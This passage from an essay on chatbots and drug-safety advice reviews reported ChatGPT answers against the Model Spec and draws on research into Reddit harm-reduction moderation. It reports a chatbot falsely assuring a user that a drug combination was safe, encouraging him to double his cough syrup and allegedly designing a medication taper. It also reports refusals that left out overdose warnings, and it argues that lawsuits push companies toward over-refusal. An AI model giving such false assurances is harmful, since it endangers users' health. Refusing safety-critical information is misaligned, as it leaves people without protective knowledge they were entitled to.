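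Gringras marked models down for refusing to give a schedule for reducing alprazolam, whereas the parents in the epilepsy case are suing because ChatGPT allegedly gave their daughter a schedule for reducing her medicine. The alprazolam patient was about to run out of pills and would be in danger whatever the model did. If ChatGPT coached the woman with epilepsy off a medicine she could have kept taking, it helped to create the danger, and the harm-reduction argument for advising the alprazolam patient doesn't apply.

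The table compares the reported answers with the October 2025 Model Spec, although some of the conversations took place before OpenAI published it:

| Reported answer | How it compares with the rules |
|---|---|
| Refused to discuss kratom with Nelson | Right to withhold a dose for a strong high, but wrong to leave out the dangers and the signs of an overdose |
| Encouraged Nelson to double his cough syrup | Broke the rule on imminent harm |
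| Assured Nelson that a drug combination was safe, as his mother says | Broke the rule on imminent harm, and was false |
| Designed a schedule for reducing epilepsy medication, as the parents allege | Broke the default on medical advice, and probably the rule on imminent harm |
| Explained wheel filters to Choo and colleagues | Fits the promise of safety-critical information, but conflicts with a broad reading of "facilitation" |

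Lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, because people rarely sue over an answer that helped them. They are also more likely to sue over a bad answer than over a refusal. If someone dies after a chatbot refuses to explain the signs of an overdose, the family may never think to check the log, which would contain only the refusal.

That imbalance gives companies a reason to be too cautious, which for a chatbot usually means refusing. Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because they fear being sued for missing something.

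### When filters remove warnings

Social media companies faced this choice before chatbot developers did. Harm-reduction groups have complained that platforms removed their posts warning about dangerous batches of drugs. Such warnings may include a drug's name, a description of the pills and where people bought them, so a filter can easily mistake them for dealers' advertisements. Wang and colleagues worry that language models' safeguards could similarly censor safety information.

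For *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed experienced moderators of Reddit forums where people discuss their drug use. The moderators have to judge how dangerous a post is, which can require knowledge of pharmacology. They also respond to members in crisis and watch for signs of danger in the drug market, sometimes with little time to act.

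The moderators' aims often conflicted with those of the platform. Wang and colleagues found that rules meant to limit a company's legal liability can directly oppose a forum's efforts to keep its members safe. If a moderator deletes a frank warning because it may break the platform's rules, members may not learn about a bad batch. Interviews can explain how this happens, but they can't show how many people were hurt because a warning was deleted.

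A chatbot can answer at once, even when no forum volunteer is awake, but there are no other members to correct its mistakes. If someone on a forum posts that a drug combination is safe, a person who has seen it kill a friend may reply angrily. No one else was in Nelson's conversation with ChatGPT, which had picked up his tone.

Wang and colleagues recommend that moderation tools set out the considerations a moderator has to balance, instead of sorting posts into just allowed and forbidden. They also suggest letting moderators instruct these tools with examples as well as detailed rules. OpenAI already uses examples for shoplifting, where the contrast between a shopkeeper's question and a thief's makes the intended distinction fairly clear. A pair of examples about drugs, one asking how to avoid overheating and the other how to get a stronger high, would give its models and the people who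 test them similar guidance.
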